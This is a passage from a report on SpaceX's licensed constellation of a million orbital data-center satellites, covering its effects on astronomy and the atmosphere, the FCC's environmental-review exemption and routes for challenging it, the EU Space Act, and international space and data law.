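Jangid and colleagues made less favorable assumptions. They tilted the arrays 20 degrees toward the ground, which makes bright reflections more likely, and scaled them for 400 kilowatts, which gives about 1,700 square meters. In their model, 84% of the streaks were brighter than magnitude 7, and the most common brightness was about magnitude 6. SpaceX could probably make the satellites fainter with smaller arrays and more carefully chosen angles. But it had published no results from its own brightness models when the astronomical society replied in March, and the satellites' actual brightness can't be measured because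 none have flown.

SpaceX's target also applies to "operational brightness", meaning how bright a satellite is at its working altitude. Boley and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the satellites, or about 70,000 in a complete constellation, would be climbing to that altitude or coming down from it at any time. This assumes that each trip takes two months and a satellite lasts five years. These satellites would often be lower, and therefore brighter, and might not be able to hold the best angle for limiting their brightness. A failed satellite that was tumbling could flash brightly.

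If SpaceX did reach magnitude 7, almost all of the satellites would be invisible to the naked eye, and they would do much less damage to Rubin's detectors. They would still leave streaks, which by Hainaut's figures would be about 400 times as bright as the faintest object Rubin can detect in one exposure. The astronomical society said astronomers chose magnitude 7 for a modest number of satellites and never meant it to make a million acceptable.

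Astronomers can also plan around satellites, since SpaceX publishes their predicted positions. Jangid and colleagues think this works for at most a few thousand bright satellites. It might work better for the rings if SpaceX kept them narrow, because observers would know which part of the sky to avoid. When Boley and colleagues let the orbital planes vary by up to 10 degrees, the satellites covered most of the sky whenever the rings were up. SpaceX's promise to limit the number of orbital planes may therefore matter almost as much as dimming the satellites.

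### Heat and radio noise

Dimming does not help with infrared light, because the satellites have to give off their heat. A radiator at about 57 °C glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometers, where the air is fairly transparent and telescopes on the ground observe dust, planets and young stars. The radiators would also keep glowing in the Earth's shadow for as long as the chips were running, so infrared astronomers could not avoid the glow by waiting for the middle of the night.

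The American Astronomical Society expects the satellites to make such observations nearly impossible. This prediction goes further than the published evidence, since neither Hainaut nor Jangid and colleagues modeled infrared light as seen from the ground. SpaceX replied that no widely accepted standard exists and that it would develop one with the National Science Foundation. The company has not said what limit it could meet.

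Radio astronomers have better protection from the satellites' deliberate signals because the licence allows radio only as a backup. SpaceX also has an agreement with the National Science Foundation and the National Radio Astronomy Observatory under which Starlink satellites avoid beaming signals directly at radio telescopes. SpaceX told the FCC that nobody had reported a harmful incident.

The astronomical society was also worried about unintended radio noise. All electronics give off some, so a satellite makes noise even with its transmitter off. Each Starmind satellite would run a cabinet full of powerful chips, unlike anything on a Starlink satellite. SpaceX could shield them, but it gave the FCC no estimate of how much noise would escape. Measuring the first satellite's noise before launch and again in orbit would be a fairly easy way to find out.

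### How did astronomers and the FCC respond?

The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026). It also mentioned pollution and collisions. *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky* (Keith, 2026) reported that the society was still warning a week after the decision that the satellites could disrupt research. ESO also published a statement on the approval.

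Short of a refusal, the American society had also proposed that SpaceX carry out or pay for a study before launching the constellation. The study would cover the damage to telescopes funded by US taxpayers and the cost of that damage. The Bureau considers such effects outside its authority, which matches SpaceX's argument that the FCC has no jurisdiction over how bright a satellite is.

That view has a reasonable basis, since Congress created the FCC to regulate communications and reflected sunlight is not a radio signal. But the FCC could still have required SpaceX to coordinate with the National Science Foundation, as it did for Starlink in 2022, without limiting brightness. SpaceX says it has already begun talks about Starmind with the foundation, NASA and Rubin, so the condition would have been a small burden. Without it, SpaceX can end the talks at any time.

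The FCC also left out the requirement when it licensed Reflect Orbital's first mirror, which dismayed the society, according to the American Institute of Physics. The institute also reported that the FCC's new satellite rules do not consider effects on scientific observations. Astronomers are still meeting with the agency about further changes.

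## Why did the FCC not weigh the environmental effects, and can its decision be challenged?

The FCC did not weigh Starmind's effects on the environment because it considers them outside its authority. Eight weeks before it issued the licence, it voted to exempt satellites from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the main US law that makes federal agencies study such effects. Opponents can challenge the licence, but they have to ask the FCC's commissioners to overturn it before they can go to court. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has ruled for the FCC in two similar cases about Starlink. Neither ruling settled whether the FCC may decline to consider environmental effects at all.

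### What does NEPA require?

Under NEPA, which dates from January 1970, a federal agency must find out whether a "major Federal action" would significantly affect the environment before taking it. If the agency is unsure, it prepares a fairly short study called an environmental assessment. If the effects would be significant, it prepares a full environmental impact statement, which can take years. The agency may still go ahead after that, because NEPA governs how agencies make decisions but does not forbid harmful ones.

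An agency can skip both studies under a categorical exclusion, which covers types of action that normally do little harm. About 95% of NEPA analyses fell into this group in a 2014 review, according to *美聯邦通信委員會釐清衛星政策 太空活動免環保法審查* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of an article by the Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank. Since 1986 the FCC has excluded almost everything it licenses, including satellites, on the grounds that these actions have no significant effect "individually and cumulatively".

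The FCC's exceptions mostly concern structures on the ground. According to *Modernizing the Commission’s National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), a draft of the FCC's latest rule changes, an applicant had to prepare an assessment if, for example, its equipment would stand in a wilderness area, threaten an endangered species or put high-intensity white lights in a residential neighborhood.

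The usual way to get an environmental review of a satellite licence was to petition for one. If the responsible bureau agreed that the licence might have a significant environmental effect, the applicant had to prepare an assessment. In March, SpaceX told the FCC that opponents also had to show "extraordinary circumstances". It based this partly on a government-wide regulation that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality had rescinded in 2025, so opponents may have faced an easier test than SpaceX suggested. Even so, environmental groups had never won a review of a large constellation, according to *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

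### How did the FCC exempt satellites?

In August 2025 the FCC proposed to exclude operations in space from NEPA because they take place outside US territory (*Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules*, 2025). The draft order that followed on 9 September 2026 went further. It said that the launch, deployment and operation of satellites are not major federal actions, which puts them outside NEPA completely. The commissioners voted for the changes on 30 September (Neenan, *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*, 2026).

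The new rules remove the option to petition for an environmental review. A senior FCC official told Pirate Wires, a technology news site, that opponents of large constellations "want to trap that entire economy under multi-year environmental review". The FCC expects the changes to save more than $2 billion over ten years, but that estimate comes from a study of mobile phone networks. Satellite companies already had an exclusion, so they mainly gain protection from petitions and lawsuits.

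The Starmind order followed on 25 November. According to the Associated Press, the FCC said in the order that it had dismissed topics over which it lacked authority, such as environmental concerns. The Bureau did consider the danger that pieces falling during re-entry could hurt someone, because its debris rules cover that risk. Grossman quotes a passage in which the Bureau relies on SpaceX's commitment to steer its satellites "to reenter over the ocean". The Bureau therefore considered the parts of a satellite that reach the ground, but not the much larger part that vaporizes on the way down.

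### Are a million satellites too many for the old exclusion?

Critics argue that the FCC did not have anything like Starmind in mind when it excluded satellites from environmental review in 1986, and the history supports them. Iridium, the first large commercial constellation in low orbit, began service 12 years later with 66 satellites. The FCC's finding that satellites have no significant effect "cumulatively" is therefore poor evidence about the effects of a million.

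The campaign group PEER made the legal case for an environmental review in *Comment* (Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear, 2026). Dinah Bear is a former general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality, which helps agencies apply NEPA. After the decision, PEER's director, Tim Whitehouse, called it "reckless" to allow a million data centers without an environmental review.

Earthjustice, the environmental law group that filed July's request for a joint review of all the proposed orbital data centers, also asked the FCC to treat the request as a petition to deny every application until the review was complete. Studying each application separately can miss a serious effect that results from several moderate ones combined. Earthjustice relied on a 2008 case in which the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FCC over migratory birds killed in collisions with communications towers along the Gulf of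 Mexico. The FCC had refused to study the towers' combined effect because scientists disagreed about its size, and the court held that this uncertainty did not justify the refusal. Scientists are similarly unsure how metals from satellites affect the ozone layer, so the case is a useful precedent for opponents if NEPA applies at all.

### Does NEPA apply to effects from space?

SpaceX and the FCC rely on 2023 amendments to NEPA. Under one of them, a major federal action does not include activities "with effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". SpaceX argued that this exclusion covers satellites both in orbit and during their descent. TechFreedom's *FCC Should Declare NEPA Doesn’t Apply to Outer Space Activities* adds that Congress passed NEPA a few months after the first Moon landing, so it could easily have mentioned space if it had wanted the law to apply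 there.

The word "entirely" is a problem for SpaceX because its satellites would reflect light onto telescopes in Hawaii and Arizona, and winds would carry metals from burned-up satellites around the world, including over the United States. Steering a satellite to re-enter over the ocean keeps solid pieces away from people, but it doesn't keep the vapor out of American air. Even 林, whose summary largely accepts the FCC's reasoning, says research on re-entry leaves some doubt about this argument.

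Opponents may also cite *Environmental Defense Fund v. Massey*, a 1993 case about plans to burn food waste at a US research station in Antarctica. The D.C. Circuit held that NEPA applied because officials made the decision in the United States and no other country had recognized sovereignty over Antarctica. No country has sovereignty over outer space either, and the judges mentioned space in their opinion. But Morgan Lewis points out that courts have since become more reluctant to apply US laws abroad. The 2023 amendment may also have overridden *Massey* for projects whose effects stay outside the country, so opponents would do better to emphasize the effects inside the United States.

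The FCC's second argument is probably stronger. In 2023, Congress defined a major federal action as one that the agency itself determines to be under substantial federal control and responsibility. The FCC says it only licenses the use of radio frequencies and neither pays for satellites nor controls them. The definition gives the agency some discretion, which courts often respect.

But a court could reasonably find that the FCC has substantial control over Starmind. The order limits how many satellites SpaceX may deploy and at what altitudes, and SpaceX can't use the upper bands until the Bureau approves its plan for disposing of the satellites.

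### Does the FCC lack authority over the environment?

In October the US Chamber of Commerce supported the new rules, arguing that the FCC's role in licensing satellites is limited to communications (Neal 2026, *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order*). The Supreme Court has given this kind of argument some support, holding in a 2004 case about Mexican trucks that an agency does not have to study effects it has no power to prevent.

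The FCC has the power to prevent Starmind's effects, because it can refuse a licence that does not serve the public interest. It interpreted the public interest broadly when it approved the project, counting investment and American leadership in AI as benefits. In court, the FCC would have to explain why it can count benefits outside communications but not harms.

### Does any agency review the whole project?

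No federal agency is responsible for reviewing Starmind as a whole. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studies the environmental effects of launches, and SpaceX argued that a study by the FCC would be redundant. That argument is reasonable for launches, but the FAA studies them site by site and has so far considered far fewer flights than the full constellation would need. The FAA has also proposed to waive some of its own requirements.

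The FAA's work does not fill the other gaps. The agency licenses the re-entry of vehicles meant to land intact, such as Starship, but not of satellites meant to burn up. When it reviews a rocket's cargo, it leaves out matters that the FCC regulates.

| Effect | Who reviews it for Starmind | What the D.C. Circuit decided about Starlink |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | FAA, site by site | The FCC could rely on the FAA's review (2024) |
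| Collisions and debris | FCC, under its debris rules | The opponent had no right to sue (2022) |
| Metals from re-entry | No agency | The FCC's finding of no significant effect was reasonable (2024) |
| Reflected sunlight | No agency | The FCC could rely on SpaceX's efforts to dim its satellites (2024) |

### What did the courts decide about Starlink?

Viasat brought the first case after the FCC let SpaceX move some Starlink satellites to lower orbits. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2022 that Viasat lacked standing, meaning it had not shown the kind of harm that would entitle it to sue. The judges considered its fear of a debris collision speculative and held that NEPA does not protect a company from competition. They did not decide whether the FCC should have studied the environmental effects.

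The 2024 case is a more important precedent. DarkSky, a group that campaigns against light pollution, wanted the FCC to study the light and atmospheric effects of 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites. The D.C. Circuit (2024) found the FCC's refusal reasonable, but it first had to accept that DarkSky had standing, which is encouraging for astronomers who want to challenge Starmind.

The FCC examined DarkSky's evidence about Starlink and explained why the effects did not seem significant, but it declined to consider Starmind's effects. This difference is important, although SpaceX described the Starlink ruling to the FCC as if it settled the matter. Courts normally judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it made its decision, so if the D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's view of its authority, the FCC could not simply substitute its findings about 7,500 much smaller satellites.

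Any court would also have to follow *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision about a proposed 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah. The D.C. Circuit had rejected the government's review of the railway because the review did not adequately cover the oil drilling and refining that would follow. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an agency does not have to study the effects of separate projects and that judges should give agencies considerable freedom to decide how much to study.

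*Seven County* helps the FCC most on launches, which a different agency licenses, and less on the metals released when satellites re-enter the atmosphere. The Supreme Court accepted that a project's own pollution still counts when it travels downwind or downstream, and Morgan Lewis suggests that opponents could compare re-entry pollution to that. The comparison seems sound, because the metals would come from the satellites the FCC licensed. The decision also gives agencies freedom mainly in judging facts and setting the scope of a study. Judges decide for themselves what a law means, including what counts as "entirely outside" US jurisdiction.

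### How can opponents challenge the licence?

Because the Space Bureau issued the order under delegated authority, opponents can't take it straight to court. They must first file an application for review, which asks the full Commission to overturn the Bureau's decision. Before that, they can also ask the Bureau to reconsider. The FCC's general rules allow 30 days from the order's release for either step. The thirtieth day is Christmas, so the deadline is the next working day, Monday 28 December.

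| Step | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Petition for reconsideration | Space Bureau | 28 December 2026 |
| Application for review | Full Commission | 28 December 2026, or 30 days after the Bureau rules on reconsideration |
| Appeal against the licence | D.C. Circuit | 30 days after the FCC gives notice of the Commission's decision |
| Lawsuit against the September rules | A federal appeals court | 60 days after the rules appear in the Federal Register |

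Reconsideration is the better first step for anyone with new evidence, because the Commission will not consider facts or arguments that the Bureau had no chance to address. Marais and Barker's study of Starmind's pollution, for example, came out in November, long after the deadline for comments. The American Astronomical Society, Viasat and Amazon's subsidiary Kuiper are in the best position to file because they formally opposed the application. A group that did not take part would have to explain why it didn't.

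The Commission is unlikely to overturn the licence. It adopted the new NEPA rules only two months before the Bureau's decision, and its chairman has praised that decision publicly. The Commission has no firm deadline for ruling on an application for review, so opponents could wait a long time for a decision they could appeal. In the two Starlink cases, the full Commission issued the orders, so opponents could sue immediately, and the court ruled about 16 and 19 months after the orders. If the Commission took until mid-2027 to rule on Starmind, a court ruling at the same pace would come in late 2028 or early 2029.

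SpaceX can use the licence in the meantime unless the FCC or a court suspends it. A successful court challenge would not necessarily stop the project. Courts usually send the decision back to the agency for a proper study, and the Supreme Court said in *Seven County* that a flawed review does not always require judges to cancel the approval. An environmental assessment would still be valuable because SpaceX would probably have to disclose what its satellites are made of, which scientists need to know to estimate the effects of the metals.

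Reflect Orbital's mirror satellite may provide an earlier test. DarkSky and three conservation groups have asked the FCC to reverse its July approval of that satellite, partly under NEPA, and Pirate Wires expected the new rules to weaken their case. Opponents of Starmind can also challenge the rules themselves, either directly or when they appeal a licence to which the FCC has applied them. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit struck down an earlier FCC exemption for small mobile phone antennas because the agency had not justified it. Congress has since narrowed NEPA, so the FCC now has a stronger legal basis for an exemption.

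Earthjustice attorney Jan Hasselman criticized the Starmind decision in the following days, saying that so many more satellites would have "a direct impact on people's everyday lives". Grossman's 2 December account of the reaction quotes several critics but mentions no formal challenge or bill in Congress.

### What could Congress do?

Congress could settle the dispute by stating in NEPA that the law covers satellite licences, or by giving one agency responsibility for the environmental effects of large constellations. The second option would also close the gap between the FCC's and the FAA's responsibilities. A quicker route is the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress repeal a recent regulation by simple majorities in both houses. Congress could use it to repeal the September rules but not the Starmind licence, because the act does not cover decisions about a single company. President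 Trump would also have to sign the repeal, and in January 2025 he ordered agencies to put efficiency and certainty first in their NEPA procedures.

Opposition to data centers on the ground could help SpaceX. Grossman quotes a BBC report that experts saw this opposition as one reason for the Republicans' heavy losses in the November midterm elections. Politicians under pressure to keep data centers out of their districts may support putting them in orbit instead.

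## How has Europe responded, and what say do other countries have?

No other country can veto Starmind or keep its satellites from passing overhead, though foreign governments can stop SpaceX from selling computing to their citizens or building ground stations on their land. The European Union (EU) has drafted a law, the EU Space Act, that would hold foreign operators with European customers to rules on debris, brightness and environmental footprint. EU governments rejected the latest draft in December 2026, so it is unlikely to bind SpaceX soon. European companies have also studied orbital data centers of their own, but Europe has no rocket that could launch them cheaply.

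### What do Europeans want?

The FCC's decision drew little public reaction from European governments. In *A Million Satellites, Licensed. The Hard Part, Deferred*, an opinion piece published on 7 December, Kriening (2026) asked why Europe was staying silent. ESO, which has 16 member states, did issue a statement on the approval. Most other European positions predate the licence.

Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian satellite manufacturer, has made the main case for European orbital data centers, arguing that they would keep European data under European control and reduce the carbon emissions of computing. The first argument is stronger because US courts can order American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. But a European satellite would probably still carry American chips.

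ESO and other astronomers want limits on large constellations, since one country's regulator can license satellites that affect everyone's sky. Some politicians also want to restrain SpaceX, but to protect Europe's space industry. In July the French Senate adopted a resolution on the Space Act with that aim, according to Clubic's *Avec le Space Act, le Sénat hausse le ton* (2026). These two groups could easily disagree about the details, since astronomers would want strict brightness limits for every operator, while a European manufacturer might prefer rules that cost it little.

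The third view is that computing belongs on the ground. Michael Winterson of the European Data Centre Association, which represents the owners of ground data centers, said in 2024 that orbit would suit some specialist services but would not replace the existing market. He estimated that a one-megawatt data center in low orbit would need about 280 tons of rocket fuel a year. That seems far too high for a design like SpaceX's, since AI1 satellites supplying one megawatt would weigh only about 25 tons in total. The better argument for ground data centers is that chips are the largest cost both on the ground and in orbit.

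The EU is funding AI data centers on the ground. In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

### The ASCEND study

Europe's most detailed plan comes from ASCEND, a feasibility study that the EU funded with about €2 million. Thales Alenia Space led it, with partners including Airbus, the rocket maker ArianeGroup, the telecommunications company Orange and the climate consultancy Carbone 4. They published their results in June 2024.

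The partners proposed large units that robots would assemble in orbit at an altitude of about 1,400 km. Each would have a surface of 6,300 square meters, nine times the area of AI1's solar arrays. Thirteen units would supply 10 megawatts by 2036, enough to start a commercial service, and about 1,300 would supply a gigawatt by 2050.

ASCEND found the idea technically feasible and projected a return of several billion euros by 2050. That projection depends on cheap launches and on robots that can assemble large structures, neither of which Europe has. *Deep Tech to Space*, based on a later study for the European Space Agency (ESA), was less optimistic about costs.

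ASCEND concluded that orbital data centers would cut carbon emissions substantially only if Europe developed a launcher that emitted a tenth as much as existing rockets over its life cycle, including manufacturing and fuel production. ArianeGroup thought such a launcher could be ready by 2035. Reusing the rocket would spread the emissions from building it over many flights, but each launch would still release soot and water vapor.

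### Could Europe launch its own?

Europe's largest rocket, Ariane 6, can carry about 21.6 tons to low Earth orbit, and its operator hopes to reach roughly ten flights a year. Ten flights could carry at most about 216 tons, about as much as two full flights of the current Starship. The table assumes that a European satellite would match AI1's 120 kilowatts and weigh 2 to 3 tons.

| | Computing power | Equivalent number of AI1 satellites |
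|---|---|---|
| ASCEND's target for 2036 | 10 MW | 83 |
| Everything Ariane 6 could launch in a year | 9–13 MW | 72–108 |
| ASCEND's target for 2050 | 1 GW | 8,300 |
| Starmind satellites SpaceX may deploy now | 24 GW | 200,000 |
| Complete Starmind | 120 GW | 1 million |

Ariane 6 could therefore launch ASCEND's first 10 megawatts in about a year if it carried nothing else. Launching a gigawatt would take about 80 to 115 years. Ariane 6 also discards both stages on every flight, which makes it a poor match for the clean launcher ASCEND requires.

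European governments have since raised their spending on space, mostly for other purposes. In November 2025, ESA's member states pledged a record €22.1 billion, including more than €900 million for new rocket companies. Those companies are starting with small rockets that carry about a ton, which would not help much with data centers. The EU is also paying for most of IRIS², a secure communications network of about 290 satellites. Germany is preparing a €6.7 billion package for military space projects.

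Europe may be slow to provide more money for orbital computing. According to ESA (2026), ministers will meet in Rome on 15 December to prepare decisions about space exploration, but they will not make the main funding decisions until 2028. The Cyprus News Agency (2026) reported on 4 December that Andrius Kubilius, the EU's commissioner for defense and space, had warned of 30% cuts to space spending in the EU's next long-term budget. If those cuts went ahead, orbital data centers would compete with navigation, Earth observation and secure communications for less money.

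### What would the EU Space Act demand?

The European Commission proposed the Space Act in June 2025 to replace a patchwork of national laws. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, some of its obligations would apply to companies outside the EU that provide space services or space-based data to EU customers. SpaceX would have to show that it met the rules and join an EU register before it could serve those customers.

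Negotiators have changed the text several times. The 30 March 2026 draft of the Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026) sets extra duties for constellations with at least 10 satellites and stricter ones for those with at least 100. Starmind would pass both thresholds within its first few launches.

| Subject | What the drafts would require | What it could mean for Starmind |
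|---|---|---|
| Debris | Plans to avoid collisions and dispose of old satellites | SpaceX already does much of this, but might have to defend its disposal orbits in Europe too |
| Brightness | Compliance with technical standards that do not exist yet | A possible legal limit, which the FCC did not impose |
| Environmental footprint | A calculation covering the whole life cycle | SpaceX would need to account for its materials, launches and re-entries |

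The Commission proposed a fixed benchmark for satellite brightness, but the March draft leaves the limits to later standards. Standards are easier to update as engineers learn more, but SpaceX could finish designing its satellites before it knows the limits they must meet.

The footprint rule could produce useful information even if it never stopped a launch. To calculate the footprint, SpaceX would have to disclose what its satellites are made of, though it might tell only regulators. The European Parliament's industry committee wants a common method that covers effects both on Earth and in space, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). The committee would exempt small and medium-sized companies and has asked the Commission to study the space sector's effects on the climate.

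It is unclear how far the Act would cover Starmind, if at all. The Act clearly covers satellite operators that provide communications in Europe, but Starmind would sell answers from AI models and deliver them through Starlink. Oh Lam (2026) found in *Space-Based Data Providers in the EU and U.S* that the March draft's definition of a "space-based data provider" is circular and matches no existing category in EU law. SpaceX could argue that it sells ordinary cloud computing, even though it runs in orbit. Regulators could answer that the satellites themselves provide the service.

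SpaceX could also serve European customers from Memphis instead of Starmind, but the satellites would still affect Europe's sky and atmosphere. The Act's power over SpaceX therefore depends on how much the company wants European customers.

### Equivalence

A foreign operator could avoid much of the EU's checking if the Commission decided that the operator's home country had equivalent rules. According to *The Journal of Space Commerce*, the Commission would have to assess launch safety, satellite sustainability and continuous supervision. The United States and the EU have no agreement in force on authorizing space activities.

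The FCC declined to consider the effects on astronomy and the atmosphere, which makes it harder to argue that American rules are equivalent to Europe's. If the final Act covers those effects, the European Commission could accept American rules on debris but still find that they fall short on sustainability. SpaceX would then have to prove its own compliance to European regulators.

Parliament's committee wants to limit equivalence decisions to four years, renewable for one year, and to grant them only to countries that give EU operators similar access. SpaceX could therefore need several favorable decisions during its 15-year FCC licence. The Commission could use each decision to press for better behavior, but investors dislike rules that may change every few years.

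### Where does the Act stand?

The Act needs approval from both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet. In May, after nearly a year of talks, ministers still saw much work ahead, according to Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act*. Governments disagreed about who would supervise operators and how to treat foreign companies and satellites that have both civil and military uses. The Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)*, a US government summary, noted that every member state had kept a formal reservation on the text.

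In November, the Parliament's industry committee backed its own version by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and also voted to open negotiations with the Council. The center-right EPP Group's *EPP boosts competitiveness in space* presented the committee's position as good for European companies, which may help explain why such different parties supported it.

Governments were much further from agreement. SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026) reported on 8 December that they had rejected the latest draft. Parliament can't pass the law without the Council, so the next attempt will probably fall to Lithuania, which takes over the Council's rotating presidency from Ireland in January 2027.

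The Commission originally wanted the rules to apply from January 2030. A delay of a year or two would matter less for Starmind than the details of the Act, because SpaceX would launch most of any large fleet in the 2030s. An Act that exempted satellites already in orbit, or accepted the FCC's rules as equivalent, could leave the constellation almost unchanged.

### How has the United States responded?

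Before the FCC approved Starmind, the US government objected that some provisions of the Space Act "appear targeted specifically against U.S. companies" because of their size and success (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Seeking Comment on U.S. Firms’ Access to Foreign Satellite Markets*, 2026). The complaint has some basis, since SpaceX runs by far the largest constellation and rules for large fleets would affect it most. But the thresholds of 10 and 100 satellites would also apply to European networks, including IRIS², and a large fleet creates risks that a small one does not.

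The US government asked the EU to follow international guidelines, provide a clearer route to equivalence and exempt civil government missions, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Faces Legal Questions, U.S. Pushback*. The government also warned that heavy requirements could harm cooperation on subjects such as space weather.

The FCC can put pressure on Europe because foreign satellite operators need its permission to serve American customers. Since 1997 it has presumed that systems licensed by members of the World Trade Organization should have access to the US market. In March 2026 it asked whether that presumption still made sense, according to the law firm Cooley's *FCC's Space Bureau Reassesses Satellite Market Access Reciprocity* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Seeks Comment on Satellite Market Access Reciprocity* reports that about a quarter of the satellite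 systems approved under the FCC's main satellite rules have foreign licences.

The FCC then scheduled a December vote on a proposal to mirror foreign restrictions. If a country placed special conditions on American satellite companies, the FCC could place the same types of conditions on that country's companies in the United States. Chairman Brendan Carr announced the plan the day before the Starmind licence, saying that foreign nations apply "a very different" set of rules to American providers (Neenan, 2026, *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing*). The vote is on whether to ask for public comments, so any restriction would require another FCC decision.

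Copying the Space Act's technical rules would not hurt European operators much, because they would already have to meet those rules at home. Extra paperwork, delays or time limits on access would hurt more, and would give European companies that sell satellite services in the United States a reason to lobby their own governments for a milder Act. The Parliament's committee is also demanding reciprocal access, so each side could end up restricting the other in response to restrictions that neither has yet adopted.

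### Why does the Outer Space Treaty not give others a veto?

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which all the major space powers, including the United States, have joined, lets every country use space without other countries' permission. It also bars any country from claiming part of space as its territory, so France cannot keep satellites from passing over it the way it can keep aircraft out of its airspace.

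Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorize and continually supervise that activity. For Starmind, this duty falls on the United States, which meets it partly through the FCC's licence and the Federal Aviation Administration's launch licences. Another government could argue that American supervision was inadequate, particularly since no agency reviews the metals from re-entry or the light the satellites reflect. But Article VI does not give that government a vote on the licence.

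Article IX requires countries to act with "due regard" for the interests of others. If the United States had reason to believe Starmind could cause harmful interference with another country's space activities, it would have to hold consultations before going ahead. Another country with the same concern could request consultations. Article IX offers the best treaty argument for operators whose satellites share Starmind's orbits. Astronomers on the ground have a less certain case, because lawyers disagree about whether using a telescope counts as an activity in space.

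The Outer Space Treaty's consultation process doesn't require countries to reach agreement. The treaty doesn't define "due regard", has no court of its own and sets no penalty for ignoring a complaint. A country could bring a case to the International Court of Justice, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance of that court's jurisdiction in the 1980s and would have to consent to the case in some other way. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion, which would carry political weight but would not bind the United States.

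China's 2021 complaint to the United Nations about Starlink shows the limits of other countries' influence. The United States disputed that there had been a significant danger, and SpaceX kept launching.

Countries have more rights after damage occurs. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, the United States would have to pay for damage that falling pieces of Starmind caused on the ground, even if nobody had been careless. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris there in 1978. For a collision in orbit, the other country would have to prove fault. Claiming for ozone loss would be much harder, because a country would have to trace its injury to particular satellites.

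### What does the ITU control?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, coordinates the use of radio frequencies. For a constellation like Starmind, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The United States sends the ITU the planned frequencies and orbits.
2. The ITU publishes them so that other countries can identify possible interference.
3. The United States negotiates technical solutions with countries whose systems have earlier filings.
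4. The ITU records the frequencies once the network is in use, which gives them international recognition.

A country with an earlier filing can insist on protection for its radio signals, but it cannot object to a constellation's brightness, crowding or pollution. The ITU has even less to regulate with Starmind than with most constellations, because its radio rules do not cover Starmind's laser links.

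The ITU also sets deadlines to stop operators from reserving spectrum they don't use. A large constellation must begin operating within seven years of its filing, then have 10% of its satellites in place after nine years, half after 12 and all after 14. The FCC's four deadlines for Starmind follow the same intervals, which suggests that the agency took them from the ITU, but the FCC counts from the licence rather than the filing. If SpaceX missed the ITU's 10% deadline, the recorded constellation could shrink to ten times the number of satellites in orbit. That would protect other countries' access to radio spectrum, but it would not make SpaceX remove any satellites.

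National governments control radio transmitters on their own territory. They can refuse to license a Starmind ground station or Starlink terminals, and without those licenses SpaceX could not legally deliver its service directly to users there. A refusal can be hard to enforce. In 2023 an ITU board supported Iran's complaint that Starlink was operating there without permission, but people in Iran kept using smuggled terminals. A European government would have far more influence over SpaceX than Iran does, because the company has customers, contracts and ground stations in Europe.

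### Whose laws would apply to the data?

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. The United States would presumably register Starmind's satellites, so American courts could order SpaceX to preserve data or turn it over. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, already lets those courts demand data that American providers control abroad.

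The EU's General Data Protection Regulation would apply too, because it covers companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, wherever they process the data. If a clinic in Lyon sent patient records to Starmind, the clinic and SpaceX would both have legal duties, even if a satellite processed the records over the Pacific.

The rules on sending personal data abroad are less clear, because they refer to transfers to another country and orbit is not part of any country. Regulators would probably treat a transfer to SpaceX as a transfer to the United States, since an American company would receive and control the data. An EU-US agreement allows such transfers to American companies that have certified that they follow its privacy rules. A French company using its own French-registered satellite could argue that the data had never gone to another country. This is the main legal advantage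 of the sovereign orbital data centers that ASCEND proposed.

Whether the EU's AI Act applies likewise depends more on where a system is offered or used than on where its chips are, so SpaceX could not avoid it by running Grok in orbit. The Act covers companies that offer AI systems in the EU and some foreign companies whose systems produce results that people use there.

Enforcement would be harder than on the ground because police can seize a server from a data center in Dublin but can't inspect a satellite in orbit. European authorities would have to rely on fines, SpaceX's European offices and help from the United States. They could also ask for technical evidence, such as logs showing where each request was processed and when the satellite deleted the data. Banks and hospitals could demand the same evidence in their contracts, though some would probably choose a ground data center to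 avoid the uncertainty.

### Who would assess the worldwide effects?

ESO has called for a body to assess the global effects of large constellations. No US agency does this, even for Starmind alone. Such a body could combine the plans of all operators and estimate how many satellites the orbits, the atmosphere and astronomy could tolerate. It could also publish its assumptions, so that regulators in different countries would not each have to rely on an applicant's own figures.

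The obvious place to negotiate international rules would be the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, where governments already discuss debris and satellite brightness. But the committee makes decisions by consensus, so the United States or any other member could block a proposal. Its 2019 guidelines on keeping space usable are voluntary.

A scientific panel would be easier to create than a worldwide licensing authority. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, already has one. It reports at least every four years and has considered rocket launches. Governments could ask it to study re-entering satellites in more detail without negotiating a new treaty. Its findings could support standards under the EU Space Act or a country's request for consultations under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, although the panel could not revoke SpaceX's licence.
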